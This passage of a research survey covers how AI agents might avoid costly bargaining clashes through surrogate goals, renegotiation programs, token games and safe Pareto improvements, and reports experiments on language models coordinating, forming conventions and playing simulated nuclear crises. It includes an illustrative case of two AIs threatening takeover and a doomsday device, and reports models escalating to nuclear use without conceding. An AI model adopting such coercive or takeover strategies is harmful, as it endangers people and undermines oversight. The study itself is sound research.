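2. If it does, rewrite it as the ordinary threat that the rival would otherwise have made.
3. Respond to the rewritten message.

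The final prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't infer that the threat is harmless and refuse it more often as a result. A fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

The researchers tested the methods on 101 scenarios. Training and the three-prompt method worked about equally well, and much better than the simple prompt. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's response unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. In some tests and for some models, training and the simple prompt strongly changed how models behaved in other situations.

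These results suggest that developers can build the required behaviour into an agent, at least roughly. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which was an old model by 2026. The threats were also part of the scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether a real threatener would believe that the agent had the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

### Renegotiation after a clash

Alice and Bob can also prepare an alternative to the outcome that their demands would otherwise lead to. A renegotiation program makes its usual demands and, if these clash with those of another such program, proposes a less costly outcome than conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues give its structure as a short algorithm. In words, Alice's program does the following:

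1. Check whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, bargain as usual.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if both sides bargained as usual.
3. Look up which outcome each side proposes in place of that one. A proposal must leave neither side worse off.
4. If the proposals match, play Alice's part in the proposed outcome. Otherwise, play her part in the usual one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two AIs, Alice and Bob, negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. Alice demands that her values make up 50 per cent of the successor's. Bob demands 80 per cent for his, and will set off a doomsday device if she refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so Bob sets off the device.

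With renegotiation programs, Alice still demands 50 per cent and Bob still demands 80, but both also propose that, if their demands clash, each side will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, the AIs fight a less destructive conflict. Neither has accepted the other's demand or given up its chance of winning.

The two sides could go further and agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, a lottery for a disputed territory in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning a war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, Alice would win a war with a probability of 60 per cent, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. On average, war is then worth 60 − 30 = 30 to Alice and 40 − 30 = 10 to Bob, while the lottery is worth 60 to her and 40 to him. Each is better off by 30 with the lottery,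 but they have to accept the same odds or trust the same simulation to determine them. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees historical precedents in single combat and in "counting coup", the practice among Native Americans of the Plains of winning honour by touching an enemy in battle.

A renegotiation program changes the result of a clash only if the other program also renegotiates and makes the same proposal. It therefore offers nothing to an AI that merely insists on a high demand, unlike Bob's earlier program, which dropped its demand to 30 after a clash.

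But if Alice proposes a lottery and Bob proposes a simulated war, their proposals don't match and they are back to the doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule chooses an efficient outcome from the overlap. Suppose both AIs have demanded 70 of the 100 units. Alice would accept 30 each, or 45 for her and 30 for Bob. Bob would accept 30 each, or 30 for Alice and 45 for him. The only outcome in both sets is 30 each, so they get that instead of nothing.

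An AI may do better if the set of splits it accepts depends on the other side's set. Suppose Alice would accept 50 for her and 25 for Bob, and is considering also accepting 30 each. If Bob would accept only 30 each, adding that split gets her 30 instead of nothing. But if he would accept either split, the rule for choosing between them might now pick 30 each, and she would get 20 less. She can avoid this by accepting 30 each only when Bob wouldn't accept 50 for her and 25 for him.

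The AIs also need to use the same rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this isn't another bargaining problem, because each AI can adjust its set to get the same result under either rule. It then doesn't matter which rule the AIs use as long as they all use the same one, like drivers choosing a side of the road.

### Token games

Surrogate goals require other agents to verify what an AI cares about, and renegotiation programs require them to read its code. Token games need less access to an AI's inner workings. Two players each write down an action that has no effect in itself, then reveal their choices at the same time. They have committed beforehand to what they will do in the real game for each combination of choices. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add further commitments to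 this method, such as payments between the players.

The main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and Bob in which Bob has an extra action called Concede. If he concedes, she gets 8 and he gets 0 whatever she does. He would never concede voluntarily, because swerving gets him 1 if she dares (drives straight on) and 3 if she swerves. But 8 is more than their combined payoff in any other outcome, so if he concedes as part of an agreement, she can pay him enough to make both better off.

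In the token game, each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

| Choices | Original game | Token game | What the drivers do after the token choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, she pays him 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, she pays him 5 |
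| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, she pays him 4 |

Every result in the token game is at least as good for both drivers as the corresponding result in the original game. The drivers leave the result to chance only when the token game ends in a crash. They then have a 5/12 chance of really crashing, which gives each driver −9, and otherwise both swerve, which gives each 3, so each gets −2 on average.

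The risk of a real crash discourages both drivers from daring. If Bob could concede after both had chosen to dare, and Alice then paid him 4, each would end up with 4, but daring would be safe and both drivers would do it more often. The formula avoids this because it halves every difference between payoffs, which keeps the gains and risks of daring in the same proportion. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one in six. If each dares with that probability, each averages about 2.7 in the original game and 3.8 in the token game.

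Sometimes the players can keep the right proportions only by destroying some of the value an outcome produces, which economists call money burning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that burning makes SPIs possible in more games. But if an ordinary token game can't improve a two-player game, a token game with burning can benefit only one of the players.

Payments can help even in games without an extra action like Concede. In another version of Chicken, Alice gets 6 instead of 5 if she dares and Bob swerves, so this outcome has the highest total payoff. A token game with payments can raise Alice's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and also improve her payoffs in both outcomes where she swerves, without changing any of Bob's payoffs.

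Neither method can improve Alice and Bob's division of 100 units. The three efficient splits allow no Pareto improvement, so the formula must leave payoffs of 30, 50 and 70 unchanged. A straight-line formula that leaves two values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so a clash still gives each AI 0.

Alice and Bob could still benefit by selling a kind of bet to an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the AIs always carry out an outcome with the highest total payoff, here 50 each. They then make payments so that each keeps only what its original demand would have earned, and the rest goes to the bet's holder. If both demand 70, they keep nothing and the holder gets 100. If both demand 30, each keeps 30 and the holder gets 40.

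Suppose an outsider thinks each AI will independently demand 30, 50 or 70 with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, as in the opening example. The bet is then worth 31.8 units on average to the outsider. If the outsider pays that much, each AI receives 15.9 units on top of whatever its demand earns. When both demand 70, each ends up with 15.9 units instead of nothing.

The scheme needs an outsider that can't influence the game and would pay something for the bet. The AIs must not learn the price until they have played, because knowing it could change what they expect of each other. They also must not have committed to their demands before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. AIs in a commitment race could easily violate this last condition. If no outsider will bet, two separate pairs of AIs can exchange their bets, so each pair receives what the other would have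 wasted.

### How often a safe improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested most of these methods, though not the sale of bets, on two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. For each game, they checked whether a method could produce an SPI and how much the best SPI would add to the players' combined payoff. Since they couldn't know how people or AIs would play, they treated all outcomes left after removing dominated actions as equally likely.

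They compared token games with two alternatives. In the simpler one, the players agree on one outcome that is at least as good for both as anything that could otherwise happen. In the other, the players give their delegates different goals, as the parliaments did in the dispute over the desert.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average gain over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
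| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Delegates with changed goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Delegates with changed goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments produced an SPI in almost half the games, and their average gain was nearly three times that of the next best method. But in 33 per cent of all games, only one player could gain from them. The other would lose nothing by agreeing, but would have no reason to agree. If we count only games where both can gain, token games with payments do slightly better than delegates with changed goals and payments.

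Even when both players can gain, they may prefer different SPIs. This happened in about 63 per cent of the games where token games with payments could benefit both players, but in only 3 per cent of those where changing the delegates' goals without payments could. Payments make it easier to find an improvement, but they also make the players more likely to disagree about which one to choose.

Real bargains don't have random payoffs, so these percentages don't measure how often AIs could use each method. Most methods depend on dominated actions like Concede, which are rarer in larger random games. When players were assumed to also avoid any action that is worse than some random mixture of others, token games with payments produced an SPI in 51.6 per cent of games. The share for token games with money burning rose from 10.6 to 16.4 per cent.

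### Promises that outsiders can check

These methods also differ in how hard they are to enforce. Someone who tells a delegate to treat a harmless dispute like a war has to show how the delegate makes its decisions, which may be impossible with a person or a government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks instead at commitments that others can verify afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts could enforce these commitments as contracts, or a player who broke them could lose its reputation. The players can also make their own choices instead of using a delegate.

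The paper illustrates token games with two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. If both send their navies, they fight, and each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2. Each country could also claim the whole passage, including the other's waters, but international outrage makes that a bad choice for a country acting alone. But if they coordinate, one country can take the whole passage, which gives it 8 and the other −1.

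The countries can use this to pay for improvements elsewhere. They play a token game, then choose a real outcome, if necessary with a lottery that everyone can check. When only one country has chosen its navy in the token game, it gets a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole passage, and the other country gets a one-third chance. That gives them 5 and 2 on average, instead of 5 and 0. Each original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so a clash between navies should give each country −4, for example through an even chance of war or joint control. (The paper's table has −5.5, which doesn't fit its formula but would still be better than −10.)

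Countries could also agree to give up certain actions altogether, which the paper calls disarmament. Working out whether a suitable agreement exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper gives an efficient method for token games that can use lotteries.

In the paper's most powerful method, players credibly reveal what they would otherwise have done and jointly commit to an outcome that depends on what they reveal. If all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after dominated actions are removed. That includes Alice and Bob's 100-unit game, where ordinary token games fail. If both reveal that they would have demanded 70, they could agree to take 30 each. But each has to prove that it would have demanded 70, and the other can't verify this by watching what it does afterwards.

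## Would each AI adopt such a commitment of its own accord?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes both AIs better off whatever they would otherwise have demanded. An AI might still refuse one, because the other might change its demands in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it likely, but not overwhelmingly so, that advanced AIs will use SPIs without outside help. Its April 2026 agenda lists three risks that could make an AI refuse. Others that take part might bargain harder because they have less to fear from a clash. AIs that don't take part might bargain harder against those that do. The two sides might also insist on different SPIs and end up with none.

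### When a milder clash raises demands

Insurers call a problem like this moral hazard, meaning that insured people may take less care. It could affect Alice in the earlier case where the equal split stands out. She thinks Bob will demand 30, 50 or 70 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so she demands 50. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, each gets 50.

Now suppose that a clash gives each side what it would have had by conceding to the other, much as in Armstrong's version of the stepwise scheme. If Alice demands 70 and Bob demands 50, she gets 50 and he gets 30. If both demand 70, each gets 30. The table shows what each demand is worth to her on average. (The numbers are an invented illustration, not a published result.)

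| Alice's demand | Without the safety net | With the safety net |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 |
| 70 | 0.2 × 70 = 14 | 14 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 50 |

Demanding 70 now gets her at least as much as any other demand, whatever Bob does, so she no longer has a reason to demand less. If Bob reasons the same way, both demand 70 and each gets 30, whereas each would have got 50 without the safety net. The safety net improves the outcome for any fixed pair of demands, but it also changes what the AIs demand.

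A less generous safety net makes high demands less tempting. If every clash gave each AI 30, Alice would still demand 50, which would be worth 46 to her, because demanding 70 would be worth only 38. But with some beliefs, she would raise her demand even with this smaller net. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, she would demand 50 without the net, because that is worth 35 and demanding 70 is worth 28. With the net, she would demand 70, because that is worth 46 and demanding 50 is worth 44.

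An AI that adopts a surrogate goal can also weaken its own bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) describes this effect using Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose Bob can carry out a threat that would make Alice lose 100 units and himself lose 10. If the threat is fully credible, under this solution she pays him half the difference, which is 45. If she adopts a surrogate goal that she cares about just as much, and Bob would lose only 4 by carrying out a threat against it, she pays 48. She still benefits if she thinks the talks would fail more than about 3 per cent of the time, since she then avoids a real loss of 100. An AI that is almost sure of reaching a deal might refuse to adopt a surrogate goal.

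### Keeping demands as they were

Bob could protect himself by taking part only on the condition that this doesn't lead Alice to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part.

Suppose Alice's program breaks this condition by demanding 70 from AIs that accept the safety net and 50 from AIs that don't. If Bob demands 50, he gets 50 by refusing the safety net but only 30 by accepting it, so he refuses. If she demands 50 either way, he loses nothing by accepting. If she demands 70 either way, he gains by accepting, because he gets 30 instead of nothing.

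But Alice may demand 70 from everyone because she expects most AIs to take part. With the probabilities and payoffs in the table, this is her best choice if she thinks Bob is more than about 87 per cent likely to take part. She satisfies participation independence, since her demand doesn't depend on whether he does. Yet if she had known he would stay out, she would have demanded 50.

A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't. This agent meets only the weaker condition.

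It is unclear whether AIs need to meet the stricter condition, foreknowledge independence. The argument for participation independence is simple, because it ensures that Bob's bargaining position is no worse than if he had refused to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that the SPI then can't backfire when others reject it. Without foreknowledge independence, Alice might demand 70 because she wrongly expects Bob to take part, while he demands 50, and both would get nothing. If nobody had thought of the SPI, each would have got 50.

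Participation independence also seems easier to check, because Bob can read in Alice's program what it would demand if he stayed out. But to check foreknowledge independence, he would have to know which program she would have chosen if she had believed something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its formal definitions of both conditions as provisional.

### Which improvement?

AIs that leave their demands unchanged may still disagree about what should replace a conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In the earlier dispute over a territory, for example, Alice might accept only a lottery that gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning, while Bob might accept only a fair coin toss. They would then fight, even though either option would be better for both of them than war.

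Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that one side could accept whichever SPI the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This works if the other side demands a specific SPI, but an AI known to do this can expect to get the improvement it likes least. Alice and Bob can do better by each accepting a set of outcomes, as renegotiation programs allow. The sets still have to overlap, so each AI needs its own reason to include some outcome that the other will also accept.

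### A fallback that each AI would accept

DiGiovanni and colleagues identify such an outcome. They assume that the AIs submit their programs simultaneously, that each program can read the other, and that each AI knows what every outcome is worth to both. Each AI assigns probabilities, which may be badly wrong, to the programs the other might submit, and chooses the program that is best on average given those probabilities. This assumes less about the AIs than Nash equilibrium or even rationalizability does.

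The simpler of their two main results is about whether to renegotiate at all. Alice can turn any program she might submit into a renegotiation program that makes the same demands. If Bob's program proposes the same replacement for a clash as hers, she gets at least as much as with her original program, and otherwise the result doesn't change. So she never loses by being willing to renegotiate, provided that Bob's program doesn't treat her worse for it. But this doesn't settle what the two AIs should propose, so they may still fail to agree on a replacement.

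The stronger result guarantees each AI at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet minimum. In Alice and Bob's game, the efficient splits give an AI 30, 50 or 70, so each is guaranteed at least 30, the amount it would get by fully conceding to the other's highest demand.

How much this fallback helps depends on the game. In an example by Macé and colleagues, two nations can divide a territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. The worst efficient outcome for a nation is to get none of the territory, so the fallback gives each 0 instead of −50. Both could do far better by agreeing on a split. But if war meant mutual annihilation, and both nations would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, even this minimum would be enough to prevent annihilation.

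The proof relies on what each AI adds to the set of outcomes it accepts after a clash. Suppose that the demands clash and would leave both with 0, and that any division of the 100 units is available as a replacement. Alice adds every outcome that gives Bob exactly 30 and her at least 30. Bob adds every outcome that gives her exactly 30 and him at least 30. For Alice, the reasoning is as follows:

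1. If Bob accepts none of the outcomes she has added, the result is the same as before.
2. If he accepts some of them, they are at least as good for both as the result would otherwise have been. The rule that picks from the overlap must never make anyone worse off when such outcomes become available, so she doesn't lose.
3. Bob can reason in the same way about the outcomes he adds.
4. Once both have added their outcomes, both sets contain 30 each, so neither AI ends up with less than 30.

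Neither AI has to guess the other's exact proposal or give up the chance of a better result. Alice can still include a split of 70 for herself and 30 for Bob, and she gets it if Bob accepts it and the rule picks it.

She has a reason not to add anything more generous. Suppose Bob would have accepted 70 for her and 30 for himself. If she also adds an even split, he can remove the 70-30 outcome from his set and get 50, which leaves her with 20 less. If everything she adds gives him exactly 30, he can't gain by removing outcomes in this way.

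Other proposals had reached the same minimum under different conditions. Yudkowsky's stepwise scheme guarantees it if all the AIs use the scheme, but Macé and colleagues note that he didn't prove each AI would prefer to use it. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that players who talk before a game get at least this much if they know each other's strategies, but might not if their strategies are only rationalizable. With renegotiation programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues don't need to require that players know each other's strategies, but they have to make assumptions about the players' beliefs.

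The proof shows that Alice loses nothing by adding the fallback, but not that she gains. She would also lose nothing by adding only the outcome she likes best. If Bob did the same, Alice's set would contain 70 for her and 30 for Bob, Bob's would contain the reverse, and the two sets would not overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that an AI accepts more outcomes when doing so costs it nothing. This seems a modest assumption, because Alice has a reason to include 30 each if she thinks there is even a small chance that Bob will accept that and nothing better for her.

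The theorem can't guarantee much more than 30, even if the AIs renegotiate many times and have to improve the result in every round. Alice may expect Bob to offer slightly more each time until, in the last round, he accepts nearly everything she wants. Her best plan is then to concede as little as possible in each round. If Bob expects the same from her, they end up with barely more than 30 each.

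### What the AIs have to believe about each other

The theorem assumes that the AIs choose their programs independently, but an AI in a commitment race tries to influence what the other chooses. In unpublished work, the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choices, but it hasn't yet checked this precisely. Macé and colleagues also mention an unpublished argument that, under stronger assumptions about beliefs, AIs that move in turn would each have reason to satisfy participation independence and to renegotiate only with AIs that do the same. Without published proofs, these arguments only weakly support applying the theorem where a race has already begun.

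Choosing independently also means that Alice either doesn't treat her own choice as evidence about Bob's or ignores that evidence. An AI that follows an acausal decision theory might take it into account. The assumption that both know every payoff may be easier to relax. Macé and colleagues think AIs could handle private information by committing to disclose it under certain conditions.

A more disputed assumption is that AIs that don't renegotiate won't treat Alice worse for using a program that does. The case for it is that her renegotiation program treats such an AI, say Bob, exactly as her ordinary program would, so Bob has no obvious reason to respond to the two programs differently.

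But Bob may not look so closely at the other AI's program. An AI that reacts to every detail of the other side's program risks being exploited, so it may prefer to rely on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits this objection to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. Bob might suppose that AIs that use SPIs to prepare for a clash are also more likely to give way, and so demand more from all of them.

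Even a fairly small share of AIs that demand more from those who renegotiate could outweigh the benefit of renegotiating. Suppose Alice demands 50 and thinks that one in five of the AIs she might meet would clash with her but accept the fallback of 30 each. Renegotiating then gains her 0.2 × 30 = 6 units on average. Suppose also that 12 per cent of the AIs would let her have 50 if she didn't renegotiate, but would insist on 70 if she did. Renegotiating then loses her 0.12 × 50 = 6 units on average, so she gains nothing overall.

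Finnveden also objected to the algorithm behind the stronger result. As written, Alice's program offers the fallback to any AI whose program renegotiates in this way, however little that AI is otherwise willing to accept. This recreates the safety-net problem during the renegotiation. Suppose she would accept an even split after a clash, and Bob must choose between accepting it too and holding out for 70. Without the fallback, he gets nothing if she refuses, so he holds out only if he thinks the chance that she will accept is above five in seven. With the fallback, he gets 30 if she refuses, so a chance above one in two is enough. If he holds out and she refuses, the offer has left her 20 units worse off, because she gets 30 instead of 50.

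The theorem avoids this by assuming that her offer won't make Bob more restrictive, but the example shows why it might. The proposed repair is for Alice's program to add the fallback only if Bob's program doesn't respond by becoming more restrictive, so he would lose the 30 by holding out. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the repair looks straightforward but hasn't confirmed it formally. In *Update for readers*, the comment that sketches the repair calls it promising, though its author is "not very confident" that it works. Macé and colleagues originally described the assumptions about beliefs as mild, but the July 2026 version calls them "arguably strong".

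The repair would also make the AIs rely more on a demanding form of transparency. Alice's program has to work out what Bob's would have accepted if she had made no offer, and Bob's program has to check that she would have demanded the same if he had stayed out. In the model, programs can do this because their code is readable. Real AIs might be able to show what they will do but not what they would have done in a situation that never arises.

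Commitments that others can verify afterwards, as in the work of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, only partly solve this, because they show Bob just what Alice actually does. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know whether a surrogate goal could make such checks unnecessary. If Alice gave an AI a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, Bob might only have to verify the change in its goals. The AI would have no reason to bargain recklessly, because it would care about the surrogate threats as much as Alice cares about real ones.

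### Why not do something else altogether?

Caspar Oesterheld pointed out another gap in the case for SPIs in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains it, an SPI may make everyone better off than some default way of bargaining would, but an AI could choose something other than the default or its improved version.

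In the dispute over the desert's oil, having the commissions send only their leaders is at least as good for both countries as letting them send armies, whether or not the commissions decide to claim the desert. But Aliceland's parliament could order its commission to send an army whatever happens. If Bobbesia learned of this in time and gave way, Aliceland would get 2 rather than the 1 it gets from a diplomatic dispute. The proof that sending only leaders is an SPI therefore doesn't rule out that Aliceland would prefer to give this order.

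The same question arises for token games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that players should expect a token game to go as the original game would have gone, so they can agree that the token game is better even if they disagree about how the original would have gone. But this argument covers only the choice between those two games, and a player might hope to gain more by refusing both and committing to a demand.

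One answer, which Oesterheld discusses as "decision factorization", is to divide the choice into two steps. An AI first adopts the surrogate goal, and only then decides which other commitments to make. If Alice thinks the best response to threats is never to pay, she can adopt that policy and still care about the platinum sphere. The surrogate goal then reduces the harm she suffers when the policy fails.

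It matters whether Alice adopts the surrogate goal before or after she sets her demands. If she adopts it first, she already cares about the sphere when she sets her demands, so she has a reason not to provoke threats against it. If she sets her demands first, knowing that she will adopt the goal later, she may be reckless because the coming threats will be harmless to her. Oesterheld raises a similar worry about people. Someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years could cause problems by changing many other decisions in the meantime, such as how to train AI systems. Foreknowledge independence is meant to rule out such changes.

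DiGiovanni and colleagues' alternative is to look for an improvement on every possible program instead of on one default. "Send an army whatever happens" is also a program, and Aliceland could turn it into a renegotiation program. Aliceland would still demand the whole desert, and still get it if Bobbesia gave way. If Bobbesia's program made the same demand and accepted the same replacement for war, the two countries would avoid the war. The improvement therefore covers Aliceland's aggressive options too, but Aliceland still has to believe that Bobbesia won't demand more from a country willing to renegotiate.

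## What do present AI models do when they coordinate, bargain and commit?

Whether a focal point, a norm or a fallback prevents a clash depends on how AIs expect each other to respond. There is no direct evidence on this from high-stakes bargains, because no two AIs are known to have made irrevocable commitments in one. But researchers can observe language models in small games that contain parts of the problem, such as responding to a threat or matching a partner's choice without talking.

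### Do models see the same focal point?

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions with a short list of options for each, and a pair earned points only if both players chose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in varying orders.

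Each group's score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. A group that chooses at random scores about 1, and a group that agrees perfectly on a list of five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Group | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
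| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Llama models told they are locals | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models told they are locals | 2.80 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family matched each other about as well as people did, or better. When the researchers mixed Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people did clearly better than the mixed groups on the Nottingham questions. This fits Torges's worry that AIs from separate developers may learn different conventions.

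High scores within a group also don't show that its members would match anyone outside it. One Nottingham question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which doesn't help if the partner sees the list in another order. When the prompt recommended choosing the option least like the others, the models favoured Ontario, the only one in Canada. Their score was then 2.86, close to people's 2.88, but choosing Ontario would not match the choice most people made.

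A shared instruction sometimes helped the models coordinate much better. On a question about times of the week, people mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. After the researchers told the models that they and their partners were from Nottingham, nearly all chose Saturday night and the score rose to 4.74. But every model received the same instruction, and rival developers may not arrange for theirs to share one.

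Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve its performance and sometimes worsened it. At the higher settings, the model often wrote an elaborate justification and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first item in a shuffled list. This is weak evidence against the hope that AIs will reason their way to the same split, because the main analysis used open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) that were well behind the best models of 2026.

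### Does it survive a conflict of interest?

The same researchers tested GPT-oss on the Bargaining Table, a game similar to the disc games that people played. Two players each have a square on a board with several discs of different values. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Each player wants more discs, but a disc's distance from the two squares suggests who should have it.

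GPT-oss-120B usually behaved like a player who gives each disc to whoever is closer. It averaged 28.5 points, and its human partners averaged 32.0. Its average fell slightly, to 27.3, when the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff, and rose to 29.1 when the prompt told it to maximise the joint payoff. Without special instructions, the smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much for itself, but its partners averaged only 18.8.

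The focal point therefore still worked despite this conflict of interest, at least for the larger model. But the partners' moves came from records of games that students had played earlier, so the model never faced another AI or an opponent that could respond to it. Losing a fifth of a disc's value is also a small loss compared with losing everything, and neither side could lock in a claim before the other chose.

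*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a simpler test that is closer to Alice and Bob's problem. If both players choose option A, they get 10 and 7. If both choose B, they get 7 and 10, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. A second version swaps the payoffs, so that researchers can distinguish a model that gives way from one that just tends to pick the letter A. Overall, the paper finds that models compete in similar ways but cooperate differently, both between companies and between generations. So GPT-oss's fairly generous play is not a good guide to what other models would do.

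Such differences can make bargaining fail. Some language models keep nearly everything when they make offers in the ultimatum game. If one of them is paired with a model that rejects low offers, both may end up with nothing.

### How do populations of models settle on a convention?

When models meet repeatedly, they can build up expectations that none of them had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied this with populations of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters, but the prompt didn't mention a wider population.

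The researchers ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. In every case, the whole population settled on a single name. This took at most about 15 rounds, except with Llama 2, the oldest model. Populations of 200 also agreed on one name.

All the letters were equally good, but populations settled on some much more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual copies already preferred it. A group could also develop a preference that its members had not shown at the start. In one test with only the letters M and Q, a copy had no significant preference in its first encounter. It almost always kept its letter after a success and switched after a failure. But after failing with M and then Q, a copy went back to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of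 the time. Small differences like this add up over many encounters, so testing a model alone may not reveal which convention a population of its copies will adopt.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used a rival name, whatever their partners did. The rest of the population switched to the rival name once these committed agents made up a large enough share, which ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent depending on the model and on which name was already in use. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

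A norm against early commitments might therefore be much more fragile among AIs than among people, or much more robust. But the naming game lacks the conflict of interest that makes such a norm hard to keep. All names are worth the same to the agents, so one that gives in to a stubborn partner loses nothing by switching. In bargaining, an AI that gives in to an early demand gets a smaller share, and one that resists may lose the deal. Agents in the naming game could also punish a partner only by failing to match its name.

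The method also calls for caution. The experimenters prompted each model to predict, as an outside observer, a player's next move, then treated the prediction as the move. More generally, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently and with biases in social simulations. Newer models have also replaced all four that Ashery and colleagues used.

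### What happens when models threaten each other?

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), also known as Project Kahn, simulates crises in which a side loses something by backing down, but the result can be disastrous if neither side does. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

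On every turn, both sides chose at the same time, as in Chicken. Each announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so a threat could be a bluff. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models only in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

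| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 64% | 79% |

Threats rarely worked. The other side became less aggressive after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats or attacks, and after 18 per cent of actions at least as severe as using tactical nuclear weapons. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

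If AIs that could bind themselves behaved like this, incompatible commitments would be a serious danger, because each side would commit expecting the other to concede, and neither would. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The game's design could also explain part of the result. Every game ended with a winner, so a concession brought a model closer to defeat, and a good compromise earned no reward. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and in some scenarios a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again.

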